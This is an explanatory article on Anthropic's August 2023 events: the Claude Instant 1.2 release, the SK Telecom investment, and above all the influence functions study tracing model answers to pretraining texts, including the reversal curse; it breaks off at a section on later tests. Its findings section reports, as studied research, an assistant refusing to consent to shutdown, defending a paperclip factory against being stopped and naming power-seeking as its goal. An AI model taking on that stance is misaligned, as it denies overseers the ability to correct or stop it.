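# Anthropic in August 2023: the influence functions study, Claude Instant 1.2 and the SK Telecom investment

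## Anthropic and its language models in the summer of 2023

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of language models. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Within nine days in August 2023, Anthropic published a study that estimated which training texts contributed to a language model's answers, released Claude Instant 1.2 (a new version of its cheaper model), and announced a $100 million investment from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Anthropic and SK Telecom also planned to build a version of Claude for telecom companies.

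### The company and its products

A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, had grown too commercial. Roose (2023) gave that account in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, after several weeks at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for the New York Times. Some outlets date the founding to 2020. Dario Amodei, who had led the OpenAI teams behind the models GPT-2 and GPT-3, became chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen policy and safety at OpenAI, became president. By July 2023, Anthropic had about 160 employees.

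The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 Anthropic described itself as an AI safety and research company, and it gave its reasons that March in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The founders believed that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. They conceded that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong.

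According to Roose, the founders considered studying other firms' models. They decided against it because they thought serious safety research required powerful models of their own. Several of them had worked on "scaling laws", the mathematical relationships that let researchers predict a model's capability from the amount of data and computing power used to train it. If capability depended on scale, so did the dangers they wanted to study, and training models at that scale required processors costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

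Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because employees feared misuse. It began selling Claude on 14 March 2023, the day it published *Introducing Claude* (2023). Customers could choose between Claude, the stronger model, and Claude Instant, which Anthropic described as "lighter, less expensive, and much faster". They could use a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which let their own software send text to the model and get an answer back. Early partners included the question-and-answer site Quora, the note-taking company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Most of the uses on offer were office tasks such as summarizing, searching, drafting and writing code.

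Claude 2 replaced Anthropic's stronger model on 11 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023) reported that the public in the United States and the United Kingdom could try a test version, and that businesses paid the same API price as before. Claude Instant was still at version 1.1 at the start of August.

### Money

Outside investors paid for nearly all of this. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, put more than $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, before FTX collapsed. Google then invested in a deal that Mollman (2023) reported in February 2023, in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, as giving it roughly a tenth of the company. Jander later reported in *SK Telecom Invests $100 Million in Anthropic* that Google had paid nearly $400 million for the same share.

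On 23 May 2023, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million, its largest round of the year up to that summer. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures took part. So did SK Telecom's venture arm, although Anthropic did not name it at the time. Anthropic said it would spend the money on new products, support for businesses that used Claude, and safety research.

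Sources disagree on how much Anthropic had raised by the summer of 2023. Business Day's *Google-backed AI start-up Anthropic raises $450m in new funding round* (2023) put the total at nearly $1 billion, including the May round, and the company's valuation at nearly $5 billion. Sullivan, in *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI*, cited totals from before that round of $1 billion (PitchBook) and $1.3 billion (Crunchbase), which would bring the total after it to $1.45 billion or $1.75 billion. In mid-August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $100M from SK Telecom to build AI for telecommunications* (2023) gave Crunchbase's figure as over $1.5 billion. Anthropic was a private company and published no accounts, so about $1.5 billion is only a working estimate.

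In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained slides that Anthropic was showing to investors. According to Time's later summary, Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to build a model with the working name "Claude-Next", at an expected cost of $1 billion. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces an extract from TechCrunch's report. In it, Anthropic promises a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, after spending a billion dollars over 18 months. Training would take on the order of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on clusters with tens of thousands of graphics processors.

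Judging by the slides, $5 billion was the upper end of a fundraising goal for the whole company, and $1 billion was the estimated cost of the model. Some coverage combined the two figures and reported $5 billion as the cost of a single model. Even $5 billion was modest next to Microsoft's backing for OpenAI, which Sullivan put at about $10 billion.

The leak drew criticism because Anthropic was warning about a race while spending money to join it. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei answered that researchers could not study the safety problems of the strongest models without having such models, that some advances that made models more dangerous also made them easier to control, and that if every conscientious developer withdrew, only careless ones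 would be left. Roose found the last argument the least convincing, partly because it depends on Anthropic's motives not changing under commercial pressure.

The August study is relevant to the first answer. Anthropic's announcement of it, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), explained that earlier work of this type had stopped at models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and that most of the behavior its researchers cared about appeared only in larger ones. The study is therefore an example of safety research that needed a large model. It is weaker support for building the largest models, because the researchers said the largest one they studied was far smaller than the best models of the time.

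### How a language model is made

Software first splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." might become six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. A rarer word such as "ferryman" might split in two.

Given the first four tokens, "The ferry leaves at", the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "noon" a probability of 0.20, "six" 0.15 and "purple" almost nothing. It calculates these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations on the input tokens and its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters. The parameters are random before training, so the model's predictions are random too.

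Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. That measure is the loss, and for a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "noon" had a probability of 0.20, the loss at that point is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 0.01 would have meant a loss of 4.61, and complete certainty a loss of zero. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it. Over a whole training set the quantity to minimize is an average, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the paper behind the August announcement, write in this form:

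J(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, zᵢ for one of the N training examples, and L for the loss on that example.

The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

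new θ = old θ − η · (gradient of the loss)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the entry for one parameter is 0.4 and η is 0.1. The parameter goes down by 0.04, and the loss on "noon" falls by about 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. That one change lifts the probability of "noon" from 0.200 to about 0.203. All the other parameters move in the same step, and the gradient usually averages over many stretches of text at once, so the ferry sentence makes only a small contribution to any step. When training ends, the parameters hold the sum of all these steps, with no label to show which text caused which change. That is why it takes a special method to connect an answer with the texts behind it.

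Grosse and colleagues' paper (hereafter "the influence functions study") expresses such connections as changes in log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer. Most answers have many tokens, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. If the prompt is "The ferry leaves" and the answer is "at noon", and the model gives "at" a probability of 0.5 and then "noon" 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: −0.69 plus −1.61 makes −2.30. This is more convenient for longer answers. An answer of 100 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point, but a log-probability of about −69.

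Differences in log-probability are also easy to interpret, because a rise of 0.01 multiplies the probability by about 1.01, whatever its starting value. If adding one more copy of a ferry timetable to the training text would raise the log-probability of the answer "at noon" from −2.30 to −2.29, the answer's probability would rise from 0.100 to 0.101, and the timetable's influence on the answer would be 0.01.

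This is pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but unreliable as an assistant. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To make the model more useful, the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on chosen examples, such as well-written dialogues, or on feedback about its answers, so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. In Anthropic's variant, "constitutional AI", a second model judges how well the first follows a written list of principles and corrects it.

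Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to one industry, and Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) proposed to do this for telecom companies with feedback from SK Telecom's experts. The events of August 2023 concern different stages of model development. The influence functions study examined pretrained models, while Claude Instant 1.2 was a finished assistant and the planned Telco model was to be an existing assistant fine-tuned further. A result about pretraining text does not automatically apply to either product, and Grosse and colleagues listed the absence of fine-tuning from their study as a limitation.

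### August 2023

Grosse and colleagues submitted their paper to arXiv, a public archive for research papers, on 7 August. Anthropic announced it the next day with a summary in plain language. On 9 August, Anthropic released Claude Instant 1.2 to businesses through its API (*Releasing Claude Instant 1.2*, 2023). SK Telecom announced its investment on 13 August in *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic* (2023), and Anthropic published its own statement on 15 August. Claude 2 became available on 23 August on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers rent models from several developers.

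Little connects these events except that they all involved Anthropic and happened in the same month. Neither Anthropic's post about Claude Instant nor either company's statement about the investment mentions the study. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, links the research to the deal. He co-wrote the study, and SK Telecom said he would oversee the Telco model.

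The amount of documentation varies widely between the three events. The influence functions study is more than a hundred pages long, with formulas that other researchers can check and long extracts from the training texts it identified. The post about Claude Instant 1.2 has 205 words, according to Plushcap's *August 2023 Summaries*, and its scores come from Anthropic's own tests. The SK Telecom deal began with two short press statements about a model that did not yet exist, but years of company accounts followed. In November 2026, Lee (2026) was still working out what the stake was worth in *Anthropic's record IPO*.

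## How the study estimated the effect of a training text

In the influence functions study, Grosse and colleagues estimated how much more or less probable a given answer would be if the training data had contained one more copy of a given text. They called each prompt with its answer a query. They split the pretraining text into sequences of 512 tokens and looked for the ones that would raise the answer's probability most.

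The study estimated a text's effect mathematically, using only the finished model and the texts. The direct method would be to add the text, train the model again and compare the results. But each candidate text would need its own pretraining run, and a single run cost millions of dollars at the time. Anthropic's announcement called this approach prohibitively expensive.

### The influence function

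Influence functions come from statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimate to study how robust the estimate is to small changes in the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning.

The study gives the text in question, z, an adjustable weight ε. Training then minimizes J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ), where J is the average loss over the N training examples. Setting ε = 0 gives the training that actually took place, while at ε = 1/N the text counts as much as one more example. As ε rises from zero, the best parameters change, and the estimate uses only their rate of change at ε = 0.

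To find that rate, note that the gradient (written ∇) is zero at the lowest point of the loss:

∇J(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0

This must stay true as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so the parameters drift at the rate −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). One more step, the chain rule, converts a change in the parameters into a change in any quantity f that depends on them:

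influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **f** is the measurement. In the study it was the log-probability of the answer, given the prompt.
- **∇f(θ)** is its gradient. The ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies this list of numbers entry by entry with the list to its right and adds up the products.
- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on the text.
- **H** is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per parameter. It describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction.
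- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of H. Multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by the curvature. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the other training examples: where the loss curves sharply, the parameters can move only a little before the fit to everything else gets worse.

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss. The result is a rate per unit of weight, so dividing it by N gives the effect of one extra copy.

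A model with one parameter, θ, can illustrate the calculation. The model is trained on 100 numbers that average 2, and its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training ends at θ = 2. If the number 5 is then added, the gradient of its loss is θ − z = −3 and the curvature H is 1. If the measurement is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The formula gives −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3, and dividing by 100 gives a predicted shift of 0.03. The true new mean is 205/101, so the true shift is about 0.0297.

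The prediction is 1% too high because the formula follows a straight line from ε = 0. The true shift, 3ε/(1 + ε), curves below that line because the pull of the 5 weakens as θ approaches 5. With a million numbers instead of 100, the error would be about one part in a million.

### Why the formula fails for large networks, and what replaced it

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Both assumptions hold for the toy model and for suitably set-up logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes for such a classifier closely matched the results of retraining.

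Neither assumption holds for a large network. It has so many parameters that many different settings can fit the training data equally well. The loss is flat along the directions that connect these settings, and H has no inverse because inverting it would require dividing by zero curvature. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and to avoid fitting the data too closely. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can be negative, and the formula's meaning is no longer clear.

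Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the damage. (Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse worked on both this paper and the Anthropic study.) They deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with what happened when they retrained the network from scratch and when they continued training from the finished parameters. They also compared them with a third quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). These are the correlations for five networks that classify handwritten digits, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none:

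| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual values are rough because there were so few deletions, but the difference between the columns is too large to be due to chance. The estimates predicted the PBRF very well but were almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining. Agreement on the order of the examples was weaker for some networks (0.52 for LeNet), which matters because the Anthropic study used its scores mainly to rank texts.

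The PBRF is the result of a special kind of further training. It starts from the finished model's parameters, θˢ, and minimizes the sum of three terms:

(average change in predictions) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term uses the Bregman divergence to penalize predictions on the training data that differ from the finished model's. For a language model, this amounts to training on the old texts with the finished model's probabilities as the target instead of the actual next tokens. The middle term is the loss on the added text. The last term penalizes any change in the parameters, and the small positive number λ sets how strongly. When ε = 0, the finished model is the exact minimum of this sum, wherever its training stopped.

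Suppose the toy model's training had stopped early, at θ = 1.8. Retraining to the end with the extra 5 would take θ to 2.0297, a shift of almost 0.23, but 0.2 of that comes from finishing the interrupted training. The PBRF leaves this part out. Its shift is about 0.032 without the penalty on movement, and about 0.029 with λ = 0.1. Bae and colleagues attributed most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to the starting point, the penalty and the unfinished training. Errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

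Repeating the derivation for the PBRF gives the same formula with G + λI in place of H. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which approximates the curvature by treating the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. Its curvatures are never negative, so adding λ to each of them, which is known as damping, makes them all positive and ensures that the inverse exists. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is the exact influence for the PBRF, rather than an approximation of the classical one. The PBRF has since become a standard reformulation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents it as a response to the original formulation's poor performance in practice.

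Retraining from scratch would measure a text's contribution over the whole course of training, including the early period when the model's internal structure is still forming. The PBRF measures only how the finished model would respond to a little more of the text while staying close to its current state, so a text that mattered a great deal early on could get a low score.

### EK-FAC: making the matrix small enough to invert

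The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so it is too large for any computer to store or invert.

Koh and Liang avoided building it by using an iterative method called LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm), which approaches the answer through repeated small corrections. To divide 1 by a curvature of 0.5, for example, LiSSA halves its guess and adds 1 at every step, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on toward 2. Progress is slow in flat directions, where the curvature is low. If the curvature is 0.001, a thousand steps cover only 63% of the distance. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the whole process starts again for every query. This is one reason earlier work was limited to models of at most 300 million parameters.

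Grosse and colleagues replaced the iteration with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compact approximation of G that takes little computation to invert. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) had introduced EK-FAC as a way to train networks faster.

The models were transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where information passes between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. The study estimated influence only through the MLP layers. These layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. However, the scores probably leave out any influence that runs through the attention parameters.

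For the MLP layers, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Treat the layers as independent.** Set every entry of G that links two different layers to zero. This leaves one square block per layer.
2. **Split each block into two small factors.** A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights, and its gradient at one token is the product of the layer's input values and the gradients at its outputs. If the inputs and the output gradients vary independently of each other, the block is a product (the Kronecker product) of an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients. For M = 1,000 and P = 4,000, the full block has 16 trillion entries and the two factors together have 17 million.
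3. **Find the eigenvectors of both factors.** These are directions that a matrix stretches without turning, and the amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. Pairing every eigenvector of one factor with every eigenvector of the other gives M × P directions for the layer. The eigenvalue of each direction is its curvature.
4. **Refit the eigenvalues.** The independence assumption in step 2 distorts the curvatures, so measure them again. Compute gradients for many texts, with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, and take the average squared size of these gradients along each direction.
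5. **Add damping.** Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of its average eigenvalue. If a layer had eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 0, the average would be 3, λ would be 0.3, and the damped values would be 8.3, 1.3 and 0.3.
6. **Invert.** Express the query's gradient in terms of the directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert the result back.

Refitting is especially useful for language models because the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. The average square of that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens if they contribute independently, but with the square of that number if they all contribute the same thing. For a text of 512 tokens, the average square is 512 times larger in the second case. Grosse and colleagues expected grammatical directions to be closer to the independent case and directions related to a text's topic to be strongly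 correlated across tokens. Step 4 uses the gradient of the whole text, so it gets the average square right for each direction, though it still misses correlations between directions. The research institute appliedAI noted in a walk-through of the method that nothing guarantees in advance how small the error from the factorization will be.

EK-FAC also takes a lot of memory. For each layer the computer has to store both sets of eigenvectors and all the eigenvalues, and relative to the layer's own parameters that comes to

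(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters and needs 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25 extra numbers for each, or 21 million in total. This was too much for the 52-billion-parameter model, so Grosse and colleagues also divided each factor into two independent blocks, which halved the memory the factors needed. When they tried the same shortcut on their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, it changed the influence estimates slightly.

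### Searching the training data

Once EK-FAC has processed a query, scoring a text requires computing the gradient of the loss on that text and taking its dot product with the processed query. But every candidate text needs its own gradient, so scanning the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model. Scanning separately for each query would repeat that computation every time.

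Grosse and colleagues first tried to shorten the list of candidates with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a classic search-engine technique. It scores a text by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. In a corpus of a million documents, the study's version of the formula adds 0.69 to the score for a shared token that occurs in half of the documents and 9.2 for one that occurs in only 100. The researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and calculated influence only for those.

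This filter took little compute, but it favored texts that shared words with the query. A text that expressed the same idea in different words might be removed before its influence was calculated, and those were the texts that would show whether a model had learned something abstract. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) called the filter unworkable for this reason.

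The alternative, query batching, relies on the fact that the gradient for a training text does not depend on the query. A computer can calculate it once and use it for many queries if it can hold all the processed query gradients in memory. Each of these is as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues compressed them by replacing each large table of numbers with a rank-32 approximation, which is the product of two smaller tables, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this cuts 4 million numbers to 160,000. The compression had a negligible effect on the scores. According to the paper, memory can hold the compressed gradients for hundreds of queries, while Grosse spoke of batches of about 50.

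Batching made it possible to scan unfiltered text. To decide how much to scan, the researchers estimated how many random sequences they would need to find ten that were at least as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF-filtered list. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million.

Ten million sequences of 512 tokens make about 5 billion tokens, which is still a small sample. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Anthropic's research models of up to 52 billion parameters as trained on 850 billion tokens. If the models in the study were trained on as much text, the scan covered about 0.6% of it. The top-ranked texts are therefore the most influential in the sample, and the rest of the training data very likely contains more influential ones.

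Many of the answers studied came from a fine-tuned Anthropic assistant built on a larger model than any of the four the researchers analyzed. The researchers calculated which training texts made those answers more probable in the smaller, pretrained models. The scores can help explain how a pretrained model became able to produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it instead of another.

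### Checking the estimates

Because EK-FAC relies on several approximations, Grosse and colleagues tested it against the PBRF, which they could compute directly for small networks by doing the further training. They used two regression datasets, on concrete and on the energy use of buildings, and three sets of small images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they picked 500 random training examples, estimated the influence of each on the loss for one test example, and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. They repeated this ten times with different test examples.

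The researchers ran a similar test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries. They could only approximate the PBRF, by training for many more steps, because they could not be confident of finding the true minimum for a model of that size.

The study compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain dot product, which multiplies the gradient for the query by the gradient for the text and ignores curvature. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did on every task, and both did better than the dot product. With several test examples to process, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even counting the time to build the approximation. This surprised the researchers. Grosse said they had at first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline, too quick to be accurate.

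The test supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but it is less informative about the 52-billion-parameter model, which was 64 times as large as the largest model tested and needed the extra approximation to fit in memory. The researchers did not compare any estimates for that model with the PBRF.

The researchers also did not test whether the PBRF matches real training, as they acknowledged in the paper. They expected their method to miss changes that depend on several layers developing together, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters. Their example was the formation of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text.

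## What the study found, and how later experiments bear on it

Grosse and colleagues ran their searches on four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, none of which powered Claude. Some queries were simple sentence completions, such as "Inflation is often measured using" followed by "the Consumer Price Index". Many others were answers from the larger, fine-tuned assistant, and the scores cannot explain why it gave those answers.

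### Many texts, each with a small effect

To see how influence was distributed, the researchers scored more than 5 million unfiltered sequences per query and examined the top 500. For most queries these scores followed a power law, a distribution in which very high values are rare but far less rare than under a bell curve. The fitted exponent for one query, in which the assistant objects to being shut down, was 2.28. On the usual reading of that number, doubling the score leaves about 41% as many sequences above it, however high the starting point. (The formula printed in the paper uses the exponent differently, but only the usual reading fits the researchers' statement that the distribution has an infinite standard deviation.)

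In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues called this measure crude. It keeps small positive scores but drops the negative ones that may cancel them, so influence may be more concentrated than these figures show.

Even the highest-scoring texts had little effect on their own. In the eight queries the researchers plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability by e^0.1, or about 1.105, so a probability of 10% would become about 11%. A score of 1 would multiply it by 2.7. Producing a whole answer takes much more information than that, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts together.

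The scores alone cannot establish this, because they measure the effect of adding one *more* copy. If the training data already contained a passage a thousand times, another copy would add almost nothing, even if the model had memorized it. To check for memorization, the researchers chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete and searched for the most influential texts. Near-identical copies filled the top 100, so the method can find memorized text. But the top score was 0.452 for a stretch of the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for the second half of Tolstoy's sentence about happy families, which means another copy would raise that passage's probability by less than 1%.

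The contents of the top texts are better evidence. The researchers found no ordinary assistant answer that copied a sentence or followed a paragraph's flow of ideas. They searched the list filtered by shared words, where copies would have been easiest to find. They said the models might still have memorized text in subtler ways.

### Larger models, more abstract matches

In the "shutdown" query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little else to do with it. One, about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution, contained the word "existing", and another, about an Israeli coalition government, contained "continue existing".

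The top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query but had similar themes. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave Hal, the computer that runs their ship, and Hal is sorry that they cannot stay. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Other queries changed in a similar way between the smallest and the largest model. The numbers in this table are influence scores:

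| Query | Text for the 810-million model | Text for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem about selling clips | Court document about clips on a hoist (0.411) | Worked explanation of an average number of friends (0.081) |
| Binary search code with variables renamed A, B, C | Repetitions of A, B and C (0.149) | Java code for a similar search (0.015) |
| Spoof about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
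| Plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" over and over (0.910) | Article on the dangers of self-aware AI (0.075) |
| How inflation is measured | Textbook passage naming the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Economics questions naming the same index (0.055) |

The last row is an exception to the trend because even the smallest model's top texts for simple facts often contained the answer. The smaller model's text has the higher score in every row. This may be because the small model assigned most of these answers a low probability and benefited more from any text that contained their rarer words.

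The researchers also selected which examples to show. For the largest model, they displayed the second-ranked text for the word problem, the third for the code and the fourth for the paperclips. They usually skipped texts whose score came from a handful of tokens, though they didn't know whether those scores were errors or real influence. As a partial check, they had crowdworkers read the top texts for seven queries, and the crowdworkers judged most of the texts relevant.

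Translation gave a more controlled comparison, because only the language of the query changed. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for each of two queries, the shutdown query and a simple one about water. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same texts again. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. The researchers tested only two queries this way, but shared words cannot explain the result.

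The method also splits each score by layer. Averaged over 25,000 scores for the largest model, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for maths, code and translation. When the researchers counted only the middle third of the layers, the highest-scoring text for the inflation query discussed consumer confidence and the trade deficit but did not mention the Consumer Price Index. Many earlier studies had used only the last layer to save computation, and would probably have missed texts like this one.

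### Imitation or planning

In three of the queries, the assistant talked like a dangerous AI. It refused to be shut down in one, proposed defending a paperclip factory against attempts to stop production in another, and described its goal as gaining resources and power in the third. For the paperclip and power answers, the most influential texts in the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. For the shutdown answer, they were largely science fiction about machines with humanlike feelings.

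Grosse and colleagues inferred that the assistant was imitating behavior described in its training texts. They found no sentences nearly identical to the assistant's, so the imitation had to be fairly abstract. If the answers had come from planning, they would have expected to find influential texts about complex plans, but they found none. They considered this only weak evidence against planning, because a model might learn to plan from many texts, none of which would rank high.

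The method also misses abilities that develop through coordinated changes in several layers, and planning may well be one of them. A search could therefore return science fiction and AI-risk articles whether or not the model could plan. The findings support the claim that such texts contributed to the answers, but they provide little evidence about what else did.

### Word order and the reversal curse

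While reading the most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the researchers noticed that the office nearly always came before the name. They tested this pattern with invented facts that no model could have seen. In one query, the prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer was "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote artificial training sentences and calculated the influence of each.

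Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as it kept its meaning and the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply. Some remained, but it stayed the same when the researchers deleted everything except the name. The remaining influence therefore came from the words "Zorald Pfaff", and the model had learned nothing about who held the office. An experiment with an invented substance called gleem gave the same result.

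The effect extended to translation. One query consisted of an English passage and its Mandarin translation. A training text with English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin version, had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, and a text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020. Reversing the order therefore removed about 90% of the 0.096 gained by pairing the languages.

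Grosse and colleagues suggested that the model begins processing its input in the lower layers but forms its predictions in the upper ones. Learning to predict the name "George Washington" would then change different parameters than learning to predict what follows it. They also warned that full training might overcome the problem through processes that influence functions cannot capture.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same failure that September in *The Reversal Curse*, using experiments that actually trained models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. After training on sentences that gave a description and then a name, the largest version supplied the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the training sentences put the name first, it almost never supplied the correct name, and gave it no higher probability than a random one. The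 models could reverse the order when the fact was in the prompt.

The two results support each other well, because an influence score estimates the effect of a little more training on a finished model, and fine-tuning actually does that training. Neither result covers a full pretraining run, but Berglund and colleagues cite work that fills part of this gap. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on artificial data and found that the models completely failed to reverse facts.

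Later research has clarified when the failure occurs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A but gives it no direct practice in predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained on one direction only, the correct reverse answer gains no advantage over the wrong ones.

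Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, directly tested whether models need practice predicting the first item in order to reverse a fact. They hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, which made reversal possible. On a set of invented celebrities, one such model reached 86.4% accuracy and another 45.0%. When they never hid the first item, the models never had to predict it, and accuracy fell to zero. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. That fits the general idea behind Grosse and colleagues' explanation, though it does not test their account of the layers.

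Other training data can supply the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved models' recall of facts in the reverse direction by also training them on reversed text, with names kept intact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the failure in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the model had some success when the facts were part of a larger set of connected statements. The training data of a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also include the statement that eagles have wings, which helps the model connect eagles to birds. According to *RECALL* (2025), repeated phrases in pretraining text can also lead a model back to earlier words. The failure is therefore most likely for facts that appear in one order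 and have few links to anything else, as with Zorald Pfaff.

### Tests of the method since 2023

The word-order result has held up under real training. Whether influence functions generally pick out the right texts is less certain.

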